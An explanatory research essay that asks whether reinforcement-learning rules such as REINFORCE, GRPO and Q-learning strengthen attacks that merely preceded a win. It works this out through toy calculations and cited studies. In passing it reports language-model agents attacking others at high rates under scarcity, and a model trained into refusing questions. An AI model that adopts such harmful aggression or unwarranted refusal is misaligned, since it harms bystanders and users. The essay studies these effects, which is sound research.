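# Do reinforcement learners credit aggression that merely preceded a win?

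## What does it mean to credit aggression for a win it did not cause?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated world, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Nobody tells it which of its actions were good. When a long game ends in a win, the learning rule has to divide the credit among everything the agent did on the way, and it can divide it wrongly. This mistake would matter for aggression. If an agent happens to attack somebody shortly before it wins, the rule may make attacks more likely, even though the agent would have won just as often without them. Something similar may happen in animals. B. F. Skinner described pigeons that kept repeating whatever they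 had been doing when food arrived, although a timer released the food regardless of what they did.

At each step, a reinforcement learner, or agent, is in some *state*, the current situation, and takes an *action*. The agent then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, which in a contest might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and it usually gives each action a probability. The *return* is the total reward from some moment to the end of the episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state, which is how much better the action is than the policy's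 average choice in that state.

Marvin Minsky named the *credit assignment problem* in 1961, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Credit assignment means working out how much each of those decisions contributed to the later reward. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue that this is difficult when the agent's actions provide little information about the return that follows. They show that rare rewards cannot fully explain the difficulty, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step gives the agent frequent feedback without helping it learn which actions mattered.

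Some widely used learning rules barely distinguish between actions when assigning credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that REINFORCE and GRPO, two common methods for training language models, give every token (roughly, every word fragment) of an answer equal credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable when answers are short. But in one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a task fails, one wrong tool call on turn three receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Likewise, an attack in the opening minutes of a won game gets as much credit as any other action, whether or not it helped.

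Discounting distinguishes actions only by how long before the reward they occur. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) objects that time is an imperfect proxy for relevance, since an early action may decide the outcome while a late one has no effect. An attack immediately before the deciding contest keeps almost all of its credit under discounting, even if it did not help cause the win.

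### What counts as aggression

According to Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, most researchers define aggression as behaviour intended to harm another person who does not want to be harmed. Angry feelings do not count, because aggression is something an observer can see. This definition is hard to apply to a program, because nobody can observe its intentions and it may not have any.

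In *The Psychology of Aggression*, Buss (1961) left intent out of his definition of aggression. He thought intent implied a future goal, which did not suit a behavioural approach. More important to him, intent was a private event that a person might be unable to describe or might report inaccurately. Buss also considered inferring intent from what had reinforced the behaviour in the past. For incidental aggression, that inference is circular because an agent whose attacks had often preceded wins would appear to attack in order to win, when the open question is whether the attacks had anything to do with winning.

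Other fields define or measure aggression without requiring anger or intent. *Epilepsy, Antiepileptic Drugs, and Aggression*, a clinical review, describes a proposed category of instrumental aggression, in which harm results but anger and intent may both be absent. Animal researchers measure behavior, and the measures in *Aggression, Aggression-Related Psychopathologies and Their Models* include the time to the first bite, the number of biting attacks and the duration of threatening postures.

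*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach to measuring aggression in programs. In its game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a while. The paper measures an agent's aggressiveness as the number of times it fired divided by the time both players were in the game.

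For a study of learning rules, aggression is best defined as any act that harms, threatens or removes another agent, whatever the reason for it. This definition covers both a shot that removes a rival and a stray shot from a policy that still acts partly at random. Including stray shots is acceptable because a learning rule learns from them. However, a count of attacks is then no evidence about how a learner assigns credit. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language-model agents into a simulated world where they could gather resources, share, reproduce and attack. It found attack rates above 80% among larger models under extreme scarcity, but an attack may well benefit the attacker when resources are that short.

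### The difference an attack makes

The quantity that separates deserved from undeserved credit is the *contingency* between attack and win:

contingency = P(win | attack) − P(win | no attack)

An attack's effect on winning is the chance of winning with the attack minus the chance without it, when an intervention determines whether the attack happens. For example, an experimenter might force the attack in a random half of the episodes and block it in the rest.

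Suppose each of an agent's episodes has two steps. The agent first meets a bystander, whom it attacks with probability *p* or leaves alone. It then plays a contest against somebody else, which it wins with probability *w* whether or not it attacked. A win brings a reward of 1 and a loss brings 0. With *p* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.6, a thousand episodes contain about 200 attacks, about 120 of which are followed by wins. The agent also refrains about 800 times and wins about 480 of those contests, so it wins 60% of the time either way and the contingency is zero. Attacking, refraining and the state in which the agent chooses between them all have value *w*, so the advantage is also zero. An *incidental attack* is one that comes before a win and leaves the chance of winning unchanged.

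Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a small test with a similar structure. The agent's first action sends it down one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, its last action determines the reward, 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. On the "luck" branch, a fair coin determines the reward and the last action has no effect. An agent that collects a reward on the luck branch should therefore give its last action no credit. Of the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave it none. This supports using the advantage as a target, but a learner has to estimate it from a limited number of episodes, some of them lucky.

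An attack can also help cause a win, in which case crediting it is correct. In Gathering, neither player receives any reward for a hit, but a hit removes the competitor and leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. Leibo and colleagues found that agents learned highly aggressive policies where apples were scarce or a hit removed the victim for a long time, and milder ones where apples were plentiful or the removal was short. This looks like accurate credit assignment, even if the result is unwelcome. An attack that raises the chance of winning has a positive contingency, so more accurate credit assignment will not discourage it.

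The hard case is an attack that has no effect on the contest but is more common in the episodes that the agent wins. Suppose the agent starts half of its episodes with good armour. With armour, it wins 90% of its contests and attacks the bystander 50% of the time. Without armour, it wins 30% and attacks 10% of the time. Over a thousand episodes, it attacks in 300 and wins 240 of those, or 80%. It refrains in the other 700 and wins 360, or about 51%. Estimating the contingency from these frequencies would give 29 percentage points. An experimenter who forced and blocked attacks at random would find a 60% win rate either way, because armour would then be equally common in both groups.

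Researchers disagree about whether credit should exclude this kind of correlation. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, but describes what is to be estimated as "a pure association between them". Li and colleagues require credit to be causal, so any action that is not a cause gets zero. The two positions agree in episodes without armour effects, where the association and the causal effect are both zero. In episodes with armour effects, an association that ignores armour credits the attack, while a causal measure does not. Only the causal reading fits the question of whether a win was due to aggression.

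In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) use the name *trait hitchhiking* for the spread or decline of a trait that the reward does not target but that is correlated with something it does target. They illustrate it with the long-tailed widowbird, an African species whose males grow tail feathers about half a metre long. They argue that long tails accompany fitness without causing it, but the experiment they cite supports this only in part. In 1982 Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued the feathers on to others, which is the kind of intervention that contingency requires. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully, while those with shortened tails held their territories for as long as the others. Tail length therefore affected mating success but had no visible effect on holding territory. A claim that an attack "made no difference"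 also has to name the outcome.

Without intervention, records can fail even more badly than the armour example suggests, as an example adapted from a proof in Zhang's survey shows. An agent attacks when a hidden coin lands heads, refrains when it lands tails, and wins every time. In one world, refraining on heads would have lost the contest and attacking on tails would still have won, so attacking raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. In another, refraining on heads would still have won and attacking on tails would have lost, so attacking lowers the chance by the same amount. The agent's records are identical in both worlds, so no method that uses only those records can determine whether attacking deserves positive or negative credit.

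Zhang's solution is to restore the situation from before the action, run it once with the action and once with a substitute, and average the difference over many such pairs. The result depends on which substitute is chosen and how the agent behaves afterwards. In the bystander example, the substitute is leaving the bystander alone, and the same contest follows.

### One update, the average update and the trained agent

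The question of whether a learner reinforces incidental attacks could mean several things. Does a single update, after an attack and a win, make attacks more probable? Does the update do so on average, over all the ways the episode could have gone? Does the agent attack more at the end of training than at the start? These questions are easy to confuse, and they can have different answers.

A toy rule shows that a single update can strengthen an attack that had no effect on winning, even though the average update does not. After a win, the rule moves the probability of whatever the agent did to the bystander a tenth of the way towards 1. After a loss, it changes nothing. Suppose the agent attacks with probability *p* = 0.2. If it attacks and wins, *p* rises to 0.28. If it refrains and wins, the probability of refraining rises from 0.8 to 0.82, so *p* falls to 0.18. Since attacking doesn't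 affect the chance of winning, refraining is four times as common as attacking among wins, but it moves *p* only a quarter as far. The average change over wins is therefore 0.2 × 0.08 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.

Training changes how often each agent attacks. Each update starts from the value of *p* left by the last one, and a lucky run of attacks and wins makes attacks more common, so they are more likely to precede the next win. Under this rule, *p* fluctuates until it settles at 0 or 1. Because the average stays at 0.2, about one agent in five ends up attacking every bystander it meets, and the other four never attack anyone. An experimenter who averaged the attack rate over many trained agents would get 20%, the same as before training, and might report that training had no effect.

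The gap between an average and a single run also exists in practical algorithms, but these figures do not carry over, because those algorithms take steps of other sizes and many subtract a baseline (an expected return) from the actual return. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for language models trained with GRPO, which scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. Under this formula, a behaviour gains weight in each batch in proportion to its prevalence times its mean advantage. In a test of the matching formula for reward, a learning constant fitted on one run predicted the reward gains of 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. This is encouraging for the approach, but the test concerned rewarded qualities, not those that have no effect on reward.

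The formula predicts no growth for the incidental attack, because its true mean advantage is zero. But a batch is only a sample. If two of ten episodes happen to include an attack, the agent has a 36% chance of winning both. That batch then makes attacks more probable, unless the agent also wins the other eight.

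## Do policy-gradient methods reinforce attacks that made no difference?

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a policy's parameters to raise its expected return, using the agent's own results to estimate which direction to move them. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, as a family of learning rules for neural networks. Later methods, including those that train language models, keep its core idea.

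### From one episode to an update

Take the agent that meets a bystander and then plays an unrelated contest. Let a single number θ control whether it attacks, through *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the agent attacks half the time, and raising θ makes attacks more likely. The expected return is the sum, over both actions, of the probability π(a) of taking the action times the average return q(a) that follows it. Its slope with respect to θ is

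slope = Σ π′(a) × q(a)

where π′(a) is the rate at which the probability changes with θ. The agent cannot work this out directly, because each episode reveals the result of only one action. REINFORCE gets round the difficulty with an identity from calculus: π′(a) equals π(a) times the slope of ln π(a). Substituting gives

slope = Σ π(a) × q(a) × (slope of ln π(a))

Each term now carries the weight π(a), which is how often the agent takes that action anyway. The sum is therefore an average over the agent's own episodes, and one episode gives an unbiased estimate of it. The update is

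change in θ = α × (R − b) × score

Here α is the learning rate, R is the return, b is the baseline (zero for now) and the *score* is the slope of ln π(a) for the action the agent took. With this policy, the score is 1 − *p* if the agent attacks and −*p* if it refrains.

The same applies to a long episode. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so they disappear from the gradient. This leaves the sum of all the actions' scores, multiplied by one return. Williams remarks that this version learns especially slowly because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times".

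After a win, the update pushes to make every action in the episode more probable. If the agent keeps separate parameters for each state and visited each state only once, every action it took does become more probable. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the pushes can partly cancel, but a small enough step still makes the whole sequence of actions more probable. If the probability of attacking is *p* = 0.2 and the step size is α = 0.5, an attack followed by a win raises *p* to about 0.27, even though the attack had nothing to do with the win.

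The average update is still zero. The average score is Σ π(a) × π′(a)/π(a) = Σ π′(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the attack, the sum is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0. Because an incidental attack is independent of the return, the average update is the average return times the average score, or *w* × 0 = 0.

REINFORCE has no systematic tendency to strengthen an attack merely because it came before a win, since refraining from attack also comes before wins and gets credit for them. This holds however long the episode is and however crudely the rule spreads credit within it.

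### Agents that end up always attacking

Individual agents can drift even when the average change is zero. The clearest example is the toy rule that moves *p* a tenth of the way towards whatever the agent did before a win. Psychologists and engineers studied this rule separately, and the engineers named it *linear reward-inaction*. Williams shows that it is a REINFORCE rule in which *p* is the parameter, the baseline is zero and the learning rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).

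*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) analyses the algorithm as a way for investors to divide a fund between two traders of unknown skill. When both traders are equally good, each one's share is a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. The same holds for *p* when attacking makes no difference. Since *p* stays between 0 and 1, it must eventually settle, by a standard theorem. It can settle only at 0 or 1, because at any value in between the next win would move it again by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. For the average to stay at 0.2, about 200 of 1,000 identical agents must end at 1, give or take a dozen or so.

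The result depends on the step size staying constant. Lamberton and colleagues prove that if the steps shrink fast enough, for instance as 1/(n + 1) at the nth update, *p* converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Agents would then settle at different attack rates, and none would end up always attacking.

Reward-inaction can even lock in an attack that harms the attacker. Williams notes that the rule always has some chance of ending on the worse action, although on average it moves towards the better one. If attacking the bystander lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 50%, about 3% of agents still end up always attacking, according to a standard approximation that treats *p* as a continuous random walk.

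Under REINFORCE with the usual softmax policy, where θ sets the log-odds of attacking, an incidental attack still gets an average push of zero, and the agent's current policy still determines what it samples next. But the martingale is now θ rather than *p*. In the example above, averaging over the two possible wins gives *p* = 0.2019, slightly more than 0.2. The curve that turns θ into *p* bends upwards below one half and downwards above it, so random movement in θ pulls the average attack rate a little towards 50%. Noise alone would therefore make a population of agents that rarely attack slightly more aggressive on average, though the effect shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls.

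The softmax rule also never locks permanently into one action when the two actions are equally good. Suppose both rules start at *p* = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the agent wins 1,000 times in a row without attacking. Reward-inaction multiplies *p* by 0.9 at every win, which leaves it near 10^−48. Softmax REINFORCE moves θ by only 0.1 × *p* each time, which leaves *p* at about 0.005. Such a run has a probability of about 90% under reward-inaction but only about 1 in 1,000 under softmax, where the agent will almost certainly have attacked and won again, pushing θ back up. With a constant learning rate, θ never settles. It swings further and further in both directions, and the agent spends long stretches attacking nearly always or nearly never. An experimenter who looked only at the agent at the end of training could easily mistake one of these stretches for a learned preference.

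### What a baseline changes

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update alone, provided the baseline does not depend on the action the agent has just taken. The extra term is −b times the score, and the score averages zero. What the baseline changes is the noise. For the incidental attack, the average squared size of the update is

without a baseline: α² × *p*(1 − *p*) × *w*

with b = *w*: α² × *p*(1 − *p*) × *w*(1 − *w*)

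A baseline cuts the last factor from 0.9 to 0.09 at *w* = 0.9, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 at *w* = 0.1. It therefore helps most when the agent nearly always wins, which is also when a rule without one keeps reinforcing whatever the agent happened to do. If *w* = 0.9, *p* = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and the noise is treated as constant over 1,000 episodes, about two-thirds of agents would end with attack rates between 7% and 45% without a baseline, and between roughly 15% and 27% with one.

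With the baseline, an attack followed by a win still becomes more likely, but the step is small (0.1 instead of 1, before multiplying by the score). When the agent attacks and loses, a large step makes the attack less likely. Over many episodes these steps balance. In practice the agent has to estimate *w*, and one way Williams describes is to keep a running average of past rewards. Baselines that use hindsight or counterfactuals can remove more of the effect of luck.

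However, baselines that produce the same amount of noise can lead to different final policies, as Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction*. They started from the baseline that minimises the noise, then shifted it up or down by the same amount. They tested these baselines on a problem with three actions, which had fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using a *natural policy gradient*, a variant that rescales each update according to how much it alters the action probabilities. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 with the higher baseline reached the best action.

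This happens because, when the baseline is low, R − b is positive after almost anything the agent does, so the agent becomes more likely to do it again. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. In a simpler problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, even the action that earned 0 had a positive R − b. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs settled on that action, and larger steps made this more common. The same thing happened in a small grid world of four rooms, where agents with a low enough baseline got stuck on a policy that reached no goal.

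For an agent that receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, having no baseline is a mild form of this. Every win reinforces the actions that preceded it, and no loss makes them less likely. A bonus that the agent receives in every episode, win or lose, makes the problem worse because it has the same effect as lowering the baseline. With a bonus of 1 and *w* = 0.9, the noise factor rises from 0.9 to 3.7, and the update also reinforces attacks followed by a loss.

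The proofs that an agent can stay on the wrong action forever concern natural policy gradients. Reward-inaction belongs to this family because its factor of *p*(1 − *p*) is exactly the natural rescaling when *p* is the parameter. For the ordinary policy gradient with two actions, however, Chung and colleagues prove that the agent eventually finds the better one, though they also saw runs that stayed stuck for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the state's value as the baseline guarantees that a natural policy gradient reaches a best policy. The baseline does this by making individual updates less drastic, and the noise remains unbounded with or without it.

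These guarantees ensure only that the agent will reach a policy with the highest expected return. When attacking makes no difference to the return, always attacking is such a policy, so the agent may still learn to attack the bystander.

### Equal credit for every token

GRPO, the method mentioned earlier for training language models, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the usual formula for an attempt that either succeeds (1) or fails (0):

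advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage as its credit. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

Suppose a language-model agent makes eight attempts at a contest, wins four, and attacks a bystander in two, and that the attacks have no effect on the result. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each winning attempt has an advantage of +1 and each losing attempt −1. Because the eight advantages add up to zero, the net push on attacking is the number of attacks in winning attempts minus the number in losing ones. Two attacks can be placed among eight attempts in 28 ways. Both fall in wins in 6 of these, giving a push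 of +2, and both fall in losses in another 6, giving −2. In the remaining 16 there is one of each and the pushes cancel. The average push is zero, as it was for REINFORCE, but 12 of the 28 arrangements (43%) still change the attack rate even though the attacks had no effect on the result.

An attack that merely happens to occur in a winning attempt gets more credit when wins are rarer in the group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a successful attempt's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, whatever the attempt contains. If the agent wins only one of eight attempts, any attack in the winning attempt gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. If the agent loses only one of the eight, any attack in the lost attempt gets an equally large penalty.

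Several recent papers describe uniform credit as a failure of GRPO. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that when one good reasoning step causes a success, GRPO reinforces the irrelevant filler around it just as strongly. *TACO* (2026) makes the same point about tool use, a close parallel to the incidental attack. A tool call is reinforced whenever the attempt ends correctly, whether or not the call contributed. Both descriptions are right about a single successful attempt. But filler that is equally common in failures is penalised there just as often, and over many groups the reinforcement and penalties cancel. For behaviour that truly makes no difference, uniform credit therefore adds noise to the updates but does not bias them.

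That conclusion assumes the plain update, but practical versions of GRPO add *clipping*, which limits how far one round of training can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied GRPO with rewards drawn by coin flip, so everything the model wrote was incidental to its reward. The advantages average zero in this setting, yet the models' outputs became more deterministic during training. The researchers attribute this to clipping.

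Clipping may do this because its limit is proportional, an explanation that Chen and colleagues discuss. With a limit of 20%, an action with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96 in one round, while an action with probability 0.2 can rise only to 0.24. If so, training would tend to strengthen whatever the agent already usually does, whether that is attacking bystanders or leaving them alone. But researchers disagree about how training on random rewards works. Some report large gains in mathematics from it, others attribute those gains to test questions that the model had already seen, and others find no consistent gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping makes outputs more predictable without supplying a useful learning signal. They did not study aggression, so extending their conclusion to attack rates is an inference.

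### When the commoner strategy gains

So far the agent has chosen separately whether to attack and how to play the contest. It might instead choose among whole strategies, such as "attack and then play well", "refrain and then play well" and "play badly". In that case, even the average update can favour one of two equally good strategies.

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, illustrated this in 2026 with a toy model of three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. Each action has its own parameter in a softmax policy. The average update to an action's parameter is its probability times its advantage, because the agent learns only from actions it samples. The two good actions always have the same advantage, which is positive as long as the agent sometimes takes the bad one. So the good action that starts out more common gets the larger update. This widens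 its lead, so it keeps getting the larger update. The ratio between the two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their parameters, so the ratio keeps rising too. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues first proved this result in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026).

Suppose attacking has no effect on winning, and an agent starts out playing badly in 80% of episodes, playing well without attacking in 16%, and playing well with an attack in 4%. One in five of its good episodes then contains an attack. If the agent follows the average update until it plays badly in only 1% of episodes, that share falls below 2%. If the starting figures for attacking and refraining are swapped, the share rises from 80% to about 98%.

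The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether the agent's winning strategies were mostly aggressive or mostly peaceful before training. An agent that starts by copying peaceful players should become more peaceful as it learns to win, and one that starts by copying aggressive players should become more aggressive. The effect also requires that some other strategy does worse. If attacking and refraining are the only two options and have the same expected reward, both advantages are zero and so is the average update, as before.

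The effect depends on how the policy is built and updated. If attacking has its own parameter, separate from those that control play in the contest, improving at the contest does not change the attack rate on average. Under a natural policy gradient, the average update depends only on an action's advantage, so the ratio between two equally good strategies would stay the same. Neither case exactly describes a large neural network. Training probably changes some of its habits together and others separately, and it is hard to predict which kind aggression would be.

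Geodesic also simulated learning from limited samples, starting with the two good actions equally common. Different runs drifted to different mixtures, and they spread further apart with smaller batches and larger steps. Reward-inaction produces similar drift, but here an early lead tends to grow. Geodesic states explicitly that these models do not prove the same thing happens in language models.

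The experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues come closer, but they test a different part of the theory. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt carried label A and refused when it carried label B, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on label A alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions were the same. So training can select a whole set of behaviours, including some that were never rewarded or penalised. But Alice received more reward than Bob on the training questions, so the experiment does not test whether the more common of two equally rewarded strategies would gain in a real model. It is also not quite the trait hitchhiking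 that Soubki and colleagues describe, which requires only that a trait correlate with reward, not that fixed characters compete.

### A superstition in a video game

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, report what looks like a direct observation of an agent crediting an irrelevant action. They trained A2C, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is a learned estimate of the state's value, on four small games designed to mislead it. In DeceptiCoins, a nearby coin draws the agent onto a path with fewer coins overall. In WaferThinMints, the first nine mints earn points and a tenth kills the player. In Flower, picking flowers early prevents them from growing more valuable, and agents scored worse as they became quicker at collecting them. These three failures involve exploration, generalisation and patience, and provide little evidence about incidental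 actions.

The superstition appeared in the fourth game, Invest, where the agent can give points to one of three bankers and get more back after a delay. All five trained agents learned to invest with the banker who repaid soonest, returning 5 points for 3 after 30 time steps. They then ran to a corner on the far right of the board, waited there until the payment arrived, and ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Standing in the corner had no effect on the payment. Bontrager and colleagues compare the behavior to that of Skinner's pigeons, and assume that the agent first wandered there by chance, was there when the reward came, and kept the habit.

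The habit of going to the corner is related, but it is not aggression, because nobody gets hurt. It is also not incidental in the sense used here. It leaves the current payment unchanged, but the walk back delays the next investment and so lowers the total score. An accurate learner would therefore have a reason to drop the habit, but no reason to drop an incidental attack.

Bontrager and colleagues also raise a rival explanation. Crossing the board took roughly as long as the delay before the payment, so the agent may have used the walk as a clock to predict when the reward would come. That would explain why all five agents went to the far side, which would be unlikely to happen by accident. The choice between the top and bottom corners looks more like chance, since different agents should settle on different corners if the two are equally good, just as some reward-inaction agents end up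 attacking and others refraining. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could change the delay so that it no longer matched the walk, or block the corners during training. Bontrager and colleagues did neither, and their account of how the habit began remains a guess.

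## Do temporal-difference methods reinforce them?

Temporal-difference methods, the other large family of reinforcement learners, estimate the expected return from each state or action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They affect the probability of an attack only indirectly, through these estimates. An incidental attack can therefore become a habit if the agent's estimate is too high for attacking or too low for leaving the bystander alone. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct, because the agent seldom tries that action.

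### From a prediction error to credit

Suppose the agent expects a return of V(s) from its current state s. It acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, from which it expects V(s′). It now has a slightly better-informed estimate of what s was worth: the reward it actually received, plus the discounted value of where it ended up. The *temporal-difference error* is the new estimate minus the old one:

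δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is the discount for one step of delay. If the agent expected 0.5, received nothing and reached a state worth 0.6, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0.54 − 0.5 = 0.04. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of s rises by 0.004. The agent can make this update immediately, whereas an agent using REINFORCE must wait until the episode ends. Using one estimate to improve another is called *bootstrapping*.

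*Q-learning*, which dates from 1989, applies the same idea to actions. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and after every step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the new state. Q-learning therefore estimates what an action is worth if the agent takes the best-looking action at every later step, even when its actual next action is a random experiment.

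In this basic form, credit moves back only one step per episode. Suppose the agent attacks the bystander, then makes three moves in the unrelated contest, and the third move brings a reward of 1. Every estimate starts at 0. The first win raises the value of the third move to 0.1 and changes nothing else. If the agent keeps playing the same way, the second win raises the value of the second move to 0.009. The attack first gets credit in the fourth episode, when its value rises to 0.00007.

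*Eligibility traces* speed this up. A trace is a fading record of what the agent has recently done. An action's trace is 1 when the agent takes it, and at each later step the learner multiplies the trace by γ × λ, where λ is the *trace decay*. Whenever a temporal-difference error occurs, every recent action shares in it:

change in Q(s, a) = α × δ × trace of (s, a)

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, the trace shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step. The attack happened three steps before the winning move, so its trace at the win is 0.72³, or about 0.373. All the estimates were 0, so the error is 1, and the attack gains 0.1 × 1 × 0.373, or about 0.037. The three contest moves gain 0.052, 0.072 and 0.1. Without traces, the attack would have gained nothing from this win. With λ = 1, only the discount would have reduced its credit, and it would have gained 0.073.

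### How later wins correct the credit

The agent assigns the attack a value of 0.037, although the attack did not help it win. This is not yet a mistake, because the agent often wins the contest that follows and so can expect some return after attacking. A lasting difference between the values of attacking and refraining would be a mistake.

If the agent leaves the bystander alone in the next episode and wins again, refraining gains about 0.040. This is slightly more than the attack gained, because the first win already gave the later moves some value, and refraining now gets a share of it. When the agent loses a contest, the action it took toward the bystander usually loses value. If the agent wins 60% of its contests and keeps trying both actions, both estimates settle around 0.9³ × 0.6, or about 0.437.

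Temporal-difference learning has an advantage over REINFORCE. The attack has no effect on the contest, so attacking and refraining lead to the same next state. A one-step learner moves its estimates for both actions towards the same target, 0.9 times the value of that state, whether or not it wins the contest. Luck in the contest therefore has little effect on the comparison between the two actions. With λ = 0.8, about half of the target (51%) is the actual result of the contest, and the rest comes from intermediate estimates. Longer traces carry credit back to earlier actions faster, but they also make the estimates depend more on luck.

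The advantage shrinks if the agent can still see the results of its attack during the contest, for instance because the bystander is lying on the floor. The agent then treats the contest after an attack and the contest after refraining as different states. It has to learn each state's value from separate wins and losses, and either value may be too high for a while.

Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action provably converges to the correct values if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under REINFORCE, a win after refraining directly lowers the probability of attacking, whereas Q-learning updates the table entry for refraining only when the agent refrains.

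### A greedy agent that never tries refraining

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is called *greedy*. Suppose such an agent starts with both estimates at 0, breaks ties at random and can never receive a negative reward. While it loses, both estimates stay at 0 and it keeps choosing at random. If it then attacks the bystander and wins the contest, its estimate for attacking rises to 0.037 while its estimate for refraining stays at 0, so it keeps attacking bystanders in later contests.

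Losses cannot make the agent stop attacking. With a learning rate of 0.1, a loss removes at most a tenth of the attack's value, so that value shrinks but stays above the value of refraining, which remains exactly 0 because the agent never tries it. If the first win instead follows refraining, the agent keeps refraining for the same reason. About half of such agents end up attacking every bystander, and the other half never attack again. A single win is enough to cause this, whereas the policy-gradient agents that drifted to one extreme needed a long run of luck.

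After long training, the locked-in agent's estimate for attacking is roughly correct, at about 0.437. Refraining has the same true value, but the agent's estimate for it is 0. Its table therefore shows attacking as worth about 0.437 more than refraining, when the two are worth the same.

An agent can also learn to keep attacking when attacks harm it. If attacking cut its chance of winning from 60% to 10%, its estimated value for attacking would settle around 0.07, still above the 0 it has recorded for refraining.

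### What exploration, optimism and costs change

The usual remedy is random exploration. An *epsilon-greedy* agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability, ε, it picks one at random. With two actions and ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers attacking refrains in 5% of its encounters. Each time it refrains, its estimate for refraining moves a tenth of the way towards the target. Once the agent has learned the value of the contest, closing 90% of the gap takes about 22 tries, or about 440 encounters with bystanders.

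Exploration corrects the value estimates but does not stop the attacks. Once the values of attacking and refraining are nearly equal, small fluctuations determine which is higher. The agent attacks in 95% of encounters while attacking is ahead and in 5% while refraining is ahead. Over a long enough period, each should be ahead about equally often, so the average attack rate is about 50%, regardless of how rarely the agent attacked at first. If the agent had ten equally useless ways of attacking and one way of refraining, it would attack most of the time because most of its options would be attacks.

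With optimistic starting values, by contrast, even a greedy agent tries both actions many times while its estimates come down. Suppose both estimates for the bystander start at 1, which is more than the agent can ever earn from there. If the agent attacks and wins, the estimate for attacking falls to about 0.94, because even a win is worth less than 1. The estimate for refraining is still 1, so the agent tries that next.

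But this exploration is temporary. The greedy agent drops an action when its estimated value falls below the other's, which tends to happen after a run of bad luck. The estimate then stays at that low point until the other action's estimate falls even lower. As the low points get lower, the agent switches less often, and it may spend a very long time on whichever action it happened to be using.

A penalty of 0.05 per attack gives the agent a real reason to refrain, since attacking is then truly worth about 0.387 and refraining 0.437. This helps the greedy agent that starts from 0 only a little. If a win follows its first attack, the estimated value of attacking still rises by about 0.032, enough to lock the agent into attacking. If a loss follows, the estimate falls to −0.005, so the agent switches to refraining and stays there. The share of agents that end up always attacking falls from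 50% to at most 38%. To prevent lock-in after a first win, the penalty would have to exceed 0.37, more than a third of the value of a win.

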